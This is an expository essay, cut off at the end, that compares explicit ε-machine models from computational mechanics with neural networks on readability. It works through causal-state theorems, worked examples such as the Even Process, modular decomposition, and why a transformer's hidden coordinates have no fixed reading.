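# Why explicit discovered models are easier to read than neural networks, and what that readability costs

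## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

Computational mechanics, a branch of mathematical physics, studies what an observer must remember about a sequence's past to predict its future as well as possible. Its practitioners group past observations that lead to the same expectations. They treat each group as a state and draw a diagram of the states with labelled arrows between them, called an ε-machine. Neural networks, which underlie today's language models, also find regularities in unlabelled data, but they store them as numbers spread over many units, without a list of states.

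Two physicists at the Santa Fe Institute, Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics*, compared the two methods in a paragraph of four sentences. They made three assertions:

- Networks discover regularities, but often represent them "in ways baffling to humans".
- ε-machines present the structure they capture clearly and distinctly.
- The learning dynamics of ε-machines were, at the time of writing, less well understood than those of networks.

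The paragraph cites no evidence for "baffling" and reports no experiment, and Shalizi and Crutchfield, who wrote it, were developers of one of the two methods. Its claims therefore need testing, the one about bafflement by studying people and the one about learning dynamics by statistical analysis. Elsewhere in the paper, they wrote that nobody could say, for a general process, what kinds of mistakes a procedure for building ε-machines makes, how likely those mistakes are, or how much data would keep the error below a fixed bound. Such a theory existed only for certain kinds of processes.

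### Patterns, processes and entropy

In pattern recognition, a system sorts inputs into categories that someone chose beforehand, as a mail-sorting machine assigns each handwritten digit to one of ten classes. Pattern discovery, as Shalizi and Crutchfield use the term, aims to avoid such choices as far as possible and let the data determine which structures matter. *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series*, by Shalizi, Shalizi and Crutchfield, also distinguishes discovery from merely building predictors, since a good forecast may bring no understanding of the mechanism behind it.

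The qualifier "so far as possible" matters because both methods start with some choices already made. The theory of ε-machines, as it stood in 2000, assumed discrete symbols, discrete time steps and statistics that do not change over time. The designer of a network chooses the number of units and layers.

A *process* is a random source of symbols, and the probabilities of all the sequences it can produce define it completely. *Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable whose values have probabilities p, it is

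H = −Σ p log₂ p.

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads three times in four has about 0.81 bits. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains about one variable once another is known.

With these terms Shalizi and Crutchfield could define a pattern exactly. Sort all possible pasts into groups, and let R be the group to which the current past belongs. The grouping captures a pattern if, for some length L,

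H[next L symbols | R] < L × H[one symbol].

The right-hand side is the uncertainty an observer would face if every symbol were drawn independently. For example, suppose a stream of bits comes in threes, where the first two are random and the third is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Each bit on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so three independent draws would have 3 bits of entropy. Grouping pasts by position within the triple, and by the earlier bits still needed to determine the third, reduces this to 2 bits. The definition doesn't mention XOR or any other rule, so it applies to regularities that nobody thought to look for.

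In a *hidden Markov model*, unseen states follow one another at random and emit the symbols that an observer sees. Suppose a counter on a turnstile logs a 1 for each second in which somebody passes and a 0 for every other second. While the bar is locked, there is an even chance each second that someone pays and unlocks it. While it is unlocked, there is an even chance each second that someone walks through and locks it again. Someone who reads only the log can't see the bar but can work out the odds that it is locked. Just after a 1, it is certainly locked. One 0 later the odds are even, and after a second 0 they are two to one that it is unlocked.

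### Networks, and why predicting the next symbol counts

A neural network consists of units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The units between input and output are called hidden, and the vector of values that a layer computes for a given input is its *activation*. Training by *gradient descent* starts from arbitrary weights and measures the error E of the output. It then moves every weight w a small step η in the direction that reduces the error:

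w ← w − η ∂E/∂w.

Training repeats this step many times. In supervised learning, a person provides the right answer for each example. Becker's *Unsupervised Learning Procedures for Neural Networks* (1991), the review that Shalizi and Crutchfield cite, describes unsupervised learning as learning to encode the statistical regularities of the input without being told the correct response.

Prediction of the next symbol looks like a borderline case, because the network does receive a right answer at each step. But that answer is simply the symbol that came next, and no one had to label anything. (Many researchers now say "self-supervised".) OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) accordingly describes GPT-2, an early large language model, as unsupervised, though its training consisted of predicting the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. There is also a mathematical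 reason to count it as pattern discovery, which Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper on GPT-2, put at the base of their method. The probability of a whole sequence is a product of next-symbol probabilities:

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁).

A learner that gets every factor right therefore has the right probability for every sequence, and those probabilities are the process.

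The usual error in this kind of training is −log₂ of the probability the network gave to the symbol that came next. Its average, in bits per symbol, cannot fall below the conditional entropy of the next symbol given the past. An explicit model's errors can be measured in the same unit, so the two kinds of model can be compared on accuracy.

The XOR stream above comes from *Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990), which describes an experiment with a small recurrent network. The network had two hidden units and a memory, because it copied its hidden activations at each step and fed them back in at the next. After 600 passes through a sequence of 3,000 bits, its average error dropped at every third bit, where prediction is possible. The individual outputs showed that the network applied the XOR rule at every step, including those where the rule holds only by chance, so it would be wrong to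 conclude from the error curve that it had learned the rhythm of threes. One hidden unit responded strongly to runs of identical bits and the other to alternating bits, a different solution from the one networks find when both bits arrive at once.

This case fits poorly with a strong reading of "baffling". The code was unexpected, but Elman could describe it in a sentence because there were only two units. When he moved on to sentences with embedded relative clauses, he needed a statistical method to find the main directions in which the hidden activations varied. *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* reports "complex distributed representations" of the grammar, meaning information spread over many units. The word "often" in the claim of 2000 is probably a necessary qualification, partly because a network's size affects how hard it is to read.

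Current language models are mostly *transformers*. Unlike a recurrent network, which carries one activation forward through time, a transformer keeps a vector for every position in the text, and its layers let later positions draw on earlier ones. Each layer reads from this vector, which researchers call the *residual stream*, and adds its result to it. The largest version of GPT-2 has 48 layers, a residual stream of 1,600 numbers at each position, and about 1.5 billion adjustable numbers in all.

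### Three tests of readability

Shalizi and Crutchfield listed five criteria for any treatment of patterns: it should be predictive, show how the process stores and transforms information, allow calculation, be causal, and deal with randomness from the start. Ease of reading by a person is not among them. The claim about clarity therefore needs a yardstick of its own, and three tests will serve. A model is readable to the extent that a person can

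- *simulate* it: work out its output for a given input;
- *locate* a regularity: point to the part of the model that stores it;
- *check* a claim about all inputs, including those that nobody has tried.

Consider the turnstile again, now with every coin and every push in view. A coin unlocks the bar, a push on the unlocked bar lets one person through and locks it, and extra coins are wasted. As an explicit model it has two states:

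| State | Coin | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | go to Unlocked | bar holds, stay Locked |
| Unlocked | stay Unlocked | bar turns, go to Locked |

The network below behaves the same way. Its input is +1 for a coin and −1 for a push. Each unit takes the value 1 if its weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise. "Ready" is 1 when the next push will turn the bar. At the start, A is 0 and B is 1.

| Unit | Input | Old A | Old B | New A | New B | Constant |
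|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.7 | 0.6 | −0.8 | – | – | 0.3 |
| B | −2.1 | 0.9 | −0.5 | – | – | 0.4 |
| Ready | – | – | – | 1.3 | −1.1 | −0.2 |

Anyone with a pencil can simulate both. The network takes eight multiplications per event where the state table takes one glance.

Locating is harder. In the explicit model, the state Unlocked represents the fact that someone has paid. In the network, the combination A = 1, B = 0 represents it, but that combination isn't in the table, so one has to run the network to find it. Even then, the location is ambiguous. A and B carry the same information because each is the reverse of the other, but deleting B doesn't change the behaviour, while deleting A keeps the bar locked permanently.

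We can now check the claim that the bar never turns twice without a coin in between. In the state table, every push leads to Locked and only a coin leads out of it, so the claim holds. For the network, we have to find the worst case of each sum. After a push, A's sum is at most −1.7 + 0.3 + 0.6 = −0.8, so A is 0. B's sum is at least 2.1 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 2.0, so B is 1. Ready's sum is then −1.3, so the bar holds. This argument took three inequalities for a machine with two states, and nobody does the same by hand for a network with 1.5 billion weights.

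An explicit model can also be too large to read. No one can simulate a machine with ten thousand states by hand, though a computer can still check a claim about all inputs by going through the machine's arrows one by one. Even a model in explicit form may still give little insight. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999), a longer companion paper, dismisses the Markov models of a rival statistical method as "so many black boxes" because they reveal little about the hidden states of the process.

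### Two different trade-offs

People often say that readable models cost performance. Two separate costs hide in that sentence.

One possible drawback of readability is lower accuracy, if the readable models predict worse than other possible models. A closely related trade-off can be stated exactly. For any process there is a series of best machines, from a single state that remembers nothing up to the full ε-machine, each the smallest for its level of accuracy. Shalizi and Crutchfield called this series the "prediction frontier" and left its general shape as an open question. In Filan's *36 - Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, a podcast interview with two researchers who apply computational mechanics to neural networks, Shai describes the same kind of curve, with memory on one axis and accuracy on the other. Memory is only a proxy for readability, but a fair one, because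 a machine with fewer states is easier to understand. The ε-machine, at the top of the curve, loses no accuracy, because it predicts as well as the complete past does.

Readable models can also be hard to learn. A readable and perfectly accurate model may exist even though no known procedure can find it with the available data and computing time. Riechers points out in Filan's interview that the number of possible pasts grows exponentially with their length. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 words and word fragments allows about 2.5 billion possible pasts of length two and 127 trillion of length three. A method that has to count what follows each past separately runs out of data almost immediately. A neural network avoids these separate counts by using the same weights to process every past. But training a network isn't guaranteed to reach the best solution either. Radford and colleagues reported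 that all four sizes of their model still underfitted the training text.

The paragraph of 2000 concerns learning and does not concede that ε-machines predict worse. Even its admission about learning is narrow, because understanding how a method learns differs from the method learning well. Confusing a model's accuracy with the difficulty of learning it is a common error. If a network beats an explicit model on some benchmark, readable models of that data may be inherently less accurate, or the fitting procedure may only have missed a good one. The score alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations. Similarly, a proof that the ideal explicit model predicts optimally does not establish whether anyone can learn that model.

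### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof covers every process that satisfies its assumptions, but it cannot establish that real data satisfy them or that a person will find the resulting object clear. Prediction tests on fresh data measure accuracy and success in learning without separating the two, and they reveal little about what a model stores. For example, Elman's averaged error curve suggested that his network had learned a rhythm when it had not.

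The clearest evidence about storage comes from networks trained on processes whose states the researcher already knows. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) trained a recurrent network on strings from a small finite-state grammar, a set of rules that one can draw as states and arrows. The network could learn to recognise the grammar's strings perfectly. When they clustered its hidden activations, they found information about the entire path taken through the grammar, as far as it mattered for prediction. Such processes are small and artificial, however, and showing that a network uses the information found in its activations requires a further experiment that alters them.

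A person can inspect an explicit model converted from a trained network, but conclusions about the network depend on how closely the model matches it, including on inputs that weren't compared. Only experiments with human readers directly test whether a model is "baffling" or "clear", and their results hold for the people, tasks and model sizes involved. Real data and audits of deployed systems have the scale and mess that the other methods lack, but the true states are unknown, so a structure that an analyst discovers may be a product of the method.

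## What is proved about causal-state machines

Part of the claim about ε-machines follows from the definition of a causal state, without data or human readers. Shalizi and Crutchfield give the full proofs in their longer 1999 paper. By then, researchers had been using ε-machines for ten years and took it as evident from the construction that the machines captured a process's patterns with the least possible memory, but nobody had proved that the best machine was unique.

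### From pasts to states

Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probability to every future, however long:

past ~ past′ if and only if P(future | past) = P(future | past′) for every future.

Causal states, as Shalizi and Crutchfield put it, "record every difference (about the past) that makes a difference (to the future)". One can find them by sorting pasts in rounds. The first round groups together all pasts that give the same probabilities for the next symbol. The second splits any group whose members give different probabilities for the next two symbols, the third does the same for the next three, and so on. A group that no later round splits is a causal state.

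The ε-machine consists of these states and a table of probabilities. For every pair of states i and j and every symbol s, the table gives the probability of emitting s and moving from i to j. In a diagram of the machine, each nonzero entry is an arrow from i to j labeled with the symbol and the probability.

Every ε-machine is *unifilar*, which means that the current state and the next symbol together determine the next state. Suppose two pasts are in the same causal state and the symbol s can follow both. The probability of s is the same after either past, and so is the probability of s followed by any given future. Dividing the second probability by the first gives the probability of that future once s has occurred, which is therefore also the same for both pasts. So the two pasts, each extended by s, are in the same causal state. Shalizi and Crutchfield call this property determinism,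 as automata theorists do, although the symbols themselves may be random.

Unifilarity helps a model pass the first test of readability, simulation. A reader who knows the current state can look at the next symbol and follow the only arrow labeled with it. Without unifilarity, several arrows with the same symbol may leave one state, and the reader has to track every state the model might be in.

The *statistical complexity* of a process is the entropy of its causal states,

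C = −Σ p log₂ p,

where each p is the share of time that the process spends in one state. It measures, in bits, how much information about the past an observer must carry along in order to predict as well as possible.

### The Even Process

The Even Process, a standard example, is a stream of bits in which the runs of 1s between 0s always have even length. Tossing a fair coin repeatedly and writing 0 for every head and 11 for every tail produces it. *Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata and Recurrent Networks, Revisited* (Marzen and Crutchfield, 2019) uses it to compare predictors.

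Now suppose that an observer sees only the bits. To sort the pasts, the observer looks back to the last 0 and counts the 1s since then. If the count is even (zero included), the last pair is complete and the next bit depends on a fresh toss. If the count is odd, the stream is in the middle of a pair, and a 1 is certain to come next. Nothing else about the past affects the future, so there are two causal states:

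| State | Pasts in it | Next symbol 0 | Next symbol 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | even number of 1s since the last 0 | probability 1/2, stay in A | probability 1/2, go to B |
| B | odd number of 1s since the last 0 | never | probability 1, go to A |

Let a and b be the shares of time in the two states. The process enters B only from A, on half of its visits there, so b = a/2. As the shares add up to 1, a = 2/3 and b = 1/3. The statistical complexity is then

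C = −(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.918 bits.

The entropy rate is the uncertainty per symbol that remains for the best possible predictor. It equals the uncertainty in the next symbol given the current state, averaged over the states. This uncertainty is 1 bit in A and 0 in B, so the rate is (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × 0 = 2/3 bit. An observer who knew only that two thirds of the symbols are 1s would face 0.918 bits of uncertainty per symbol. Keeping track of the state reduces this by about a quarter of a bit.

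No fixed window of recent symbols can replace these two states. Someone who sees only 1s in the last ten symbols, or the last thousand, can't tell whether the run began an even or an odd number of steps ago. Marzen and Crutchfield point out that the only past that never reveals the state is an infinite run of 1s. An observer who starts with the long-run probabilities of the two states and then sees only 1s gives A a probability that alternates forever between 2/3 and 1/2. The probability of a run of 1s halves with every two further symbols, so the infinite run has probability zero.

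The diagram also makes it easy to check the process's defining rule for sequences of any length. Every 0 leaves the machine in A, every 1 switches it between A and B, and only A can emit a 0. The number of 1s between two 0s is therefore always even.

### What the theorems establish

Shalizi and Crutchfield compare causal states with every other way of sorting pasts into groups. The XOR stream of the previous section, with its triples of bits, illustrates the comparison. Almost every past reveals where the triples begin. Before a triple starts there is one causal state. After its first bit there are two, one for each value of that bit. After the second bit there are again two, because only the XOR of the two bits still matters. That makes five states, with a statistical complexity of about 2.25 bits. An observer who keeps both bits until the triple is complete needs seven groups and about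 2.58 bits.

**Maximal prediction.** Write S for the current causal state and R for the current group under any other sorting. For every R and every length L,

H[next L symbols | R] ≥ H[next L symbols | S] = H[next L symbols | the whole past].

The left-hand side cannot be smaller than the right-hand side because the group R is computed from the past, and a summary of the past can't leave less uncertainty than the past itself. The middle term equals the right-hand side because all the pasts in a causal state give the same probabilities for every future, so forgetting which of them occurred loses no predictive information. A person who simulates the machine by tracing its states therefore has all the information needed for the best forecast without going back to the raw sequence.

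**Refinement.** If R predicts as well as S at every length, then each group of R lies inside a single causal state, apart from pasts whose total probability is zero. This is because mixing different distributions adds uncertainty. In the Even Process, for example, merging A and B raises the average uncertainty about the next symbol from 0.667 bits to 0.918 bits. Any group that mixes pasts from two causal states increases uncertainty in this way at some length. R therefore determines S, meaning S = g(R) for some function g. In the XOR example, g takes the two stored bits and returns their XOR.

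This result helps with the second test, location. The causal state can be recovered from any optimal predictor's sorting of pasts, including that of a neural network whose activations depend only on the past. But the lemma does not specify the form of g, which might be very complicated in a large network.

**Minimality.** For every R that predicts as well as the causal states,

C(R) ≥ C(S).

This follows directly from refinement, because a function of a variable never has more entropy than the variable. The function g also sends each group to a causal state and reaches every causal state, so R has at least as many groups as there are causal states. Having fewer states mainly helps with the third test, checking a claim about all inputs, because there are fewer arrows to follow.

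Minimality holds only for an observer who wants to predict futures of all lengths. Someone who cares only about the next symbol of the XOR stream needs just three groups, "next is 0", "next is 1" and "could be either", which take only 1.25 bits. However, these groups don't form a machine that a reader can follow. When a 1 arrives in the "could be either" group, the observer can't tell which group comes next without more information about the past than the group contains.

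**Uniqueness.** If an equally good R also has C(R) = C(S), then its groups are the causal states under other names, again apart from pasts of probability zero. Shalizi and Crutchfield start from the identity

H[S] + H[R | S] = H[R] + H[S | R].

The last term is zero because R fixes S. If H[S] and H[R] are equal, then H[R | S] must also be zero, so S fixes R. Two analysts who both find the best and smallest machine must therefore find the same one, and this helps us locate stored information. In the small turnstile network of the previous section, two units carried the same information and it was unclear which of them stored it. That ambiguity can't arise over the states of an ε-machine, though it can still arise over how a device encodes them.

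**Minimal stochasticity.** Let S′ and R′ be the next states. For every R that predicts as well as S,

H[R′ | R] ≥ H[S′ | S].

Here S is the current causal state, R is the current state of a rival model that predicts equally well, and S′ and R′ are the states that follow. Given R, R′ is at least as uncertain as S′, because R′ determines S′. S′ is exactly as uncertain given R as it is given S, because R determines S and both give the next symbol the same probabilities. No equally predictive model therefore has less uncertainty about its next state than the causal-state machine. A fair coin, for example, has one causal state, so the next state is always certain. An observer who sorts pasts by the last toss predicts just as well but has two states and one bit of uncertainty about which comes next. The theorem also helps with simulation, because it keeps the randomness in moves between states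 to a minimum.

### How far the proofs reach

The theorems explain why people describe ε-machines as clear and distinct, but statistical complexity (C) measures bits of memory rather than clarity, and it weights each state by how often the process visits it. A diagram with thousands of rarely visited states can have a small C, but someone checking it still has to go through every state.

The stream itself may also give an observer a poor estimate of C. Shalizi and Crutchfield call the information that past and future share the *excess entropy*, and they prove that it never exceeds C. The two are equal only when the present state can be determined from the future. In the Even Process, for example, an even run of 1s before the next 0 shows that the machine was in A. In another stream, a 1 follows every 0 and all other symbols are fair coin tosses. Its machine also has two states, with the same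 weights, the same C of 0.918 bits and the same entropy rate, but its past and future share only about 0.25 bits. Excess entropy is therefore a lower bound on the memory of any optimal predictor, but that memory can be much larger.

The proofs also assume that the exact probability of every finite sequence is known, and that prediction uses only the past of one series. *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (Brodu and Crutchfield, 2021) loosens other restrictions of the original theory. It extends the approach to continuous values and continuous time, and replaces the assumption of unchanging statistics with the weaker assumption that the same past leads to the same prediction whenever it occurs. The theorems do not cover how to estimate the states from finite data.

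### Infinitely many states

The most serious limit on readability is in the definition of causal states. Shalizi and Crutchfield say the set of these states can be finite, countably infinite, a continuum, "or something stranger still".

A source with only two hidden states shows this. In state A it always emits a 1, then stays in A or moves to B with equal chance. In state B it either emits a 1 and stays, or emits a 0 and returns to A, again with equal chance. This is the log of the turnstile from the previous section with 0 and 1 exchanged, where A is the locked bar and B the unlocked one. The source isn't unifilar, because a 1 emitted in A may lead to either state.

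An observer who sees only the symbols can hold a *belief state*, a list of each hidden state's probability given the symbols so far. To update it after a new symbol, the observer weights each possible move by its chance of producing that symbol, adds the weights for each destination and rescales the totals to sum to 1.

A 0 always leaves the source in A, so the belief in A is then 1. Suppose that n ones follow. If the source is still in A, it must have stayed there n times, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. If it is in B, it moved there at one of the n steps, and each of these n routes also has probability 1/2ⁿ. The belief in A is therefore

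(1/2ⁿ) / (1/2ⁿ + n/2ⁿ) = 1/(n + 1).

Only B can emit a 0, and it does so with probability 1/2, so the next symbol is 0 with probability n/(2(n + 1)).

| Ones since the last 0 | Belief in A | Probability of a 0 next | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3/16 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| n | 1/(n + 1) | n/(2(n + 1)) | (n + 1)/2ⁿ⁺² |

The third column never repeats a value, so two pasts with different counts give different probabilities for the next symbol and belong to different causal states. Since there are infinitely many counts, there are infinitely many causal states.

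The source spends half its time in each hidden state, so it has 1 bit of memory, while the statistical complexity of its output is about 2.71 bits. This is consistent with the minimality theorem, which compares only ways of sorting pasts. The hidden states A and B do not sort pasts, because a past that ends in a 1 never shows which state the source is in. A model that generates a process can therefore be much smaller than any model that predicts it optimally. Which model is easier to read depends on what the reader wants to do. The two-state diagram shows how the source produces its output, but forecasting from it also requires updating the probabilities of the hidden states after each symbol.

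A machine with infinitely many states can still be readable. In this one, a single formula covers all the states, and a reader can find the current state by counting the 1s since the last 0. Merging all counts of nine or more also loses little accuracy, and it gives a unifilar machine with ten states. The merged state uses one probability for a 0 where the true values lie between 0.45 and 0.5, so the error there is below 0.05, and the process spends only about 1 per cent of its time in that state.

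The example is mild because every 0 removes the uncertainty and restarts the count. Many sources have no symbol that does this. Brodu and Crutchfield note that hidden Markov models that aren't unifilar typically generate processes with uncountably many causal states, so one has to work directly with the belief states, which they call mixed states. The ε-machine of such a process has too many states to list, so it isn't an explicit model if that means a model whose parts a person can list. A person can still write down the small generator and the rule for updating beliefs. Researchers have since looked for the same belief states inside trained transformers.

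### The number of possible machines

Even a finite set of states can be connected in many ways. A machine's topology is its pattern of arrows and symbols, with the probabilities unspecified. For machines that emit 0s and 1s, Marzen and Crutchfield give counts of 1,338 topologies with four states and more than a million with six. They describe this growth as faster than exponential, so they limited their experiments to machines with at most four states.

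These figures matter far more for learning a machine than for reading one. In a unifilar machine with two symbols, at most two arrows leave each state, so a six-state machine has at most twelve arrows and its diagram fits on an index card. A reader needs to follow only that diagram, while a learning procedure has to choose among the million candidates. The uniqueness theorem doesn't shorten the search, because it guarantees only that there is one right answer.

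### Splitting large machines into modules

A machine with ten thousand states might still be readable if it could be split into small parts. In *From monoliths to modules*, Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025) study when this is possible for *transducers*, machines that use an internal state to turn an input sequence into an output sequence. Transducers have their own kind of ε-machine, whose causal states group pasts that include both inputs and outputs.

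One of their examples is an agent that moves on a grid. A single machine for its position needs a state for every cell. Moving left or right changes only the column, and moving up or down changes only the row, so one machine can track the column and another the row. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells, two machines with 100 states each replace one with 10,000.

Such a division loses nothing if the pieces fit together in the right way. Let one transducer turn an input X into an output Y, and let a second read both X and Y and produce Z. Boyd and colleagues prove that if each of the two is the minimal optimal predictor for its own task, then the pair is the minimal optimal predictor for the whole. Their argument rests on a factorisation. For any future inputs,

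P(future Y and Z | past) = P(future Z | future Y, past) × P(future Y | past).

Two pasts that agree on both factors also agree on the product. Conversely, two pasts that agree on the product agree on both factors, because summing the product over all futures of Z gives the second factor, and dividing the product by the second factor gives the first. The pair of small states therefore distinguishes exactly the same pasts as the large machine. A person can read the small diagrams one at a time, and together they are as detailed as the large one.

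To find the pieces, one needs a test of whether one stream could be the input that drives another. Boyd and colleagues define a quantity called acausality,

AC = Σₜ I[outputs before t; inputs from t on | inputs before t],

where I[a; b | c] is the information that a and b share once c is known. It is zero exactly when some transducer could turn the inputs into the outputs, because in that case past outputs hold no extra information about inputs still to come. Their procedure looks for the smallest set of streams that the remaining streams could drive, splits it off as a module and repeats the search on what is left.

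A related measure covers cases where the analyst also knows the hidden states. Boyd and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary Mars rover. The camera image splits off because the rover's commands affect it only through the rover's position. The weather also splits off, because nothing the rover does changes it. Battery and temperature stay in one module because the heater draws on the battery and the battery's efficiency depends on the temperature, so neither can be predicted without the other.

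The rover example also shows how demanding the conditions are. The streams must be exactly independent of each other once the right variables are known, and even a weak coupling prevents a perfect split. The proofs cover only arrangements without feedback, so they don't apply to an agent whose later inputs depend on its earlier outputs. The calculation requires joint probabilities over long histories and can be intractable. The method sorts several observed streams by which of them drives which. It doesn't break a single stream into factors, and written text appears to be a single stream.

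Boyd and colleagues acknowledge these limits and add that they have not tried the method on trained models or real data. If several smallest modules tie at some step of the search, the final division can depend on how the analyst breaks the tie. Although the large machine is unique, two analysts could therefore divide it differently and point to different modules as the place where a regularity is stored. So far the result shows that some large machines have readable parts, but not how common such machines are.

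### Why the word "causal" is contested

The term "causal state" suggests a stronger notion of causation than the definition contains. Shalizi and Crutchfield wrote that causality enters their theory "only in an extremely weak sense". They start from David Hume's view that one kind of event causes another if the second always follows the first, and they replace "always" with a fixed set of probabilities. They give two reasons for calling the states causal. Given the current state, each new symbol determines the next state, so the earlier state counts as a cause of the later one. And because the machine is minimal, no further event can come between the two states and make them independent. They saw the weakness of this notion as an advantage because it can be tested by observation alone.

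The word "causal" is open to objection because many statisticians and philosophers use "cause" for something that would change the outcome if somebody altered it. An ε-machine built from observed sequences doesn't show what such a change would do. The causal states of the turnstile log are counts of the seconds since somebody last passed. These counts summarise what an observer knows and aren't parts of the turnstile. If a mechanic props the bar open, people will walk through at a different rate, which nobody could work out from the log's ε-machine. An auditor can therefore use such a machine to say what to expect after a given past, but not to claim that removing a part would stop the behaviour.

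"Predictive state" fits the definition better than "causal state", and some of the literature has moved towards it. Marzen and Crutchfield note that causal states are also called "predictive state representations", a term from reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act from rewards. Brodu and Crutchfield call the relation that groups the pasts "predictive equivalence", but they still call the groups "causal states" and write of a process's "internal causal dependencies". Boyd and colleagues use "causal" in another sense, calling a relation between inputs and outputs causal if future inputs cannot influence past outputs.

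## Why a network's hidden state has no fixed reading

Two networks that predict a process equally well can have quite different activations. The definition of an ε-machine, by contrast, determines its states, so two analysts who work it out for the same process get the same ones. Gradient descent changes a network's weights to lower the error, which depends only on the network's outputs. If two settings of the weights give the same output for every input, they have the same error, and gradient descent doesn't favor the one that a person could read. Lehman and Stanley (2026) likewise write in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* that performance alone leaves the learned representation underspecified. Some training schemes add a penalty on large weights, which favors some of these settings over others, but smaller weights aren't necessarily easier to read.

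### Three hidden codes for one process

In the Even Process, the next symbol depends only on whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even (state A) or odd (state B). Marzen and Crutchfield give a recurrent network with a single hidden unit that keeps track of this:

h′ = x(1 − h).

Here x is the newest symbol, h the old activation and h′ the new one. A 0 resets the unit to 0, and a 1 switches it between 0 and 1, so h is 0 in state A and 1 in state B. A logistic readout then turns h into a probability:

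P(next symbol is 0) = 1 / (1 + e^−(wh + w₀)).

With w₀ = 0, this gives the correct value of 1/2 in state A. With w = −20, it gives about two in a billion in state B, where the true value is zero. You can read the parity directly from h.

Now put the same two states at two arbitrary points in the plane, A at (0.4, −1.3) and B at (1.4, 0.7). Call the two activations a and b. The update becomes

(a, b)′ = (0.4, −1.3) + x(1.4 − a) × (1, 2),

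and the readout uses −4a − 8b − 8.8 in place of wh + w₀. That expression is 0 at the first point and −20 at the second, so this network gives exactly the same probabilities as the first one after every sequence. Neither activation is the parity. Still, an analyst who recorded a few hundred activations would notice that they fall on only two points, and could soon work out what the points stand for.

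In a third code, which is harder to read, the network also keeps a clock bit c that alternates between 0 and 1 whatever the input. One unit stores c, and another unit, q, is 1 when the parity and the clock differ. Whether the state is A or B, q and c are each 1 half the time in the long run. Neither unit alone carries any information about the parity, but together they determine it, since the parity is the XOR of q and c. A readout with its own hidden layer can compute this XOR, so the predictions are again the same. Someone who tested the units one at a time would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't track parity.

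### Which changes of coordinates keep the function

The second code is the first rewritten in different coordinates, while the third uses extra memory to do additional computation. The operations on either side of a network's hidden layer determine how freely its coordinates can be changed.

Between linear stages, the hidden state can undergo any invertible linear change of coordinates without affecting the network's output. Suppose a network computes the hidden state W₁x and then multiplies it by W₂. For any invertible matrix M, we can replace W₁ with MW₁ and W₂ with W₂M⁻¹. The output is then W₂M⁻¹MW₁x, which equals W₂W₁x. The hidden state is now MW₁x, and each of its coordinates may be a mixture of all the old ones.

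Most layers apply a fixed function φ to each unit separately, so that the network computes W₂φ(W₁x). A change of coordinates M now works only if some invertible matrix N satisfies φ(Mz) = Nφ(z) for every z, because W₂ can then absorb N⁻¹. Reordering the units always satisfies this. What else does depends on φ:

| Function applied to each unit | Changes allowed besides reordering |
|---|---|
| ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0 | multiply a unit by a positive number |
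| tanh, for which φ(−z) = −φ(z) | reverse a unit's sign |
| logistic, for which φ(−z) = 1 − φ(z) | reverse a unit's sign and adjust the next layer's constants |

In general, the table lists all the allowed transformations. A rotation fails with ReLU because it can change the result. ReLU turns the point (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the point by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Particular networks can allow transformations that the table doesn't list. For example, a ReLU unit that never receives a negative value behaves like a linear one.

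A layer of ten tanh units can be written in 10! × 2¹⁰ equivalent ways, or about 3.7 billion. None of them makes the layer harder to read, because each unit keeps its own pattern of activity, though its sign and number may change. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning its individual axes are special to the computation.

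No operation in a transformer singles out the axes of its residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream through one matrix and adds its result through another. Applying an invertible matrix M to everything that enters the stream, and M⁻¹ wherever a layer reads from it, leaves the outputs unchanged. In the largest GPT-2, M would have 1,600 × 1,600 entries, or about 2.6 million numbers that the outputs don't determine. Something similar happens inside each attention head, the component that selects which earlier positions to draw on. Its scores depend only on the product of two matrices, so the intermediate vectors can be written in any coordinates.

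Normalisation layers reduce this freedom. Before a layer reads the stream, many transformers divide the vector by its length, or subtract the mean of its coordinates and then divide by their spread. Barez and colleagues treat this step, for a fixed input, as roughly a linear map plus a constant and a single rescaling factor. But the factor differs between inputs, so later weights can no longer undo a change of coordinates that changes the relative lengths of vectors. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, but doubling the first coordinate gives them lengths of about 7.2 and 8.5. Normalisation then divides them by different amounts, and no fixed matrix further on can undo both divisions. Later weights can still undo rotation, reflection and rescaling of the whole vector, though if the layer also subtracts the mean, the rotation has to preserve the direction in which all coordinates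 are equal. (The next matrix can absorb the adjustable factors that normalisation layers usually include.) A rotation can still spread what one unit held over all 1,600.

### Distributed representation and superposition

Researchers have long described networks in which one concept is spread over many units and each unit helps represent many concepts. Barez and colleagues trace this description to 1986 work by Hinton and others. They also cite *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, for the newer hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions. A feature here is a direction in activation space that represents some property of the input.

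Three features fit into two dimensions if they point 120 degrees apart:

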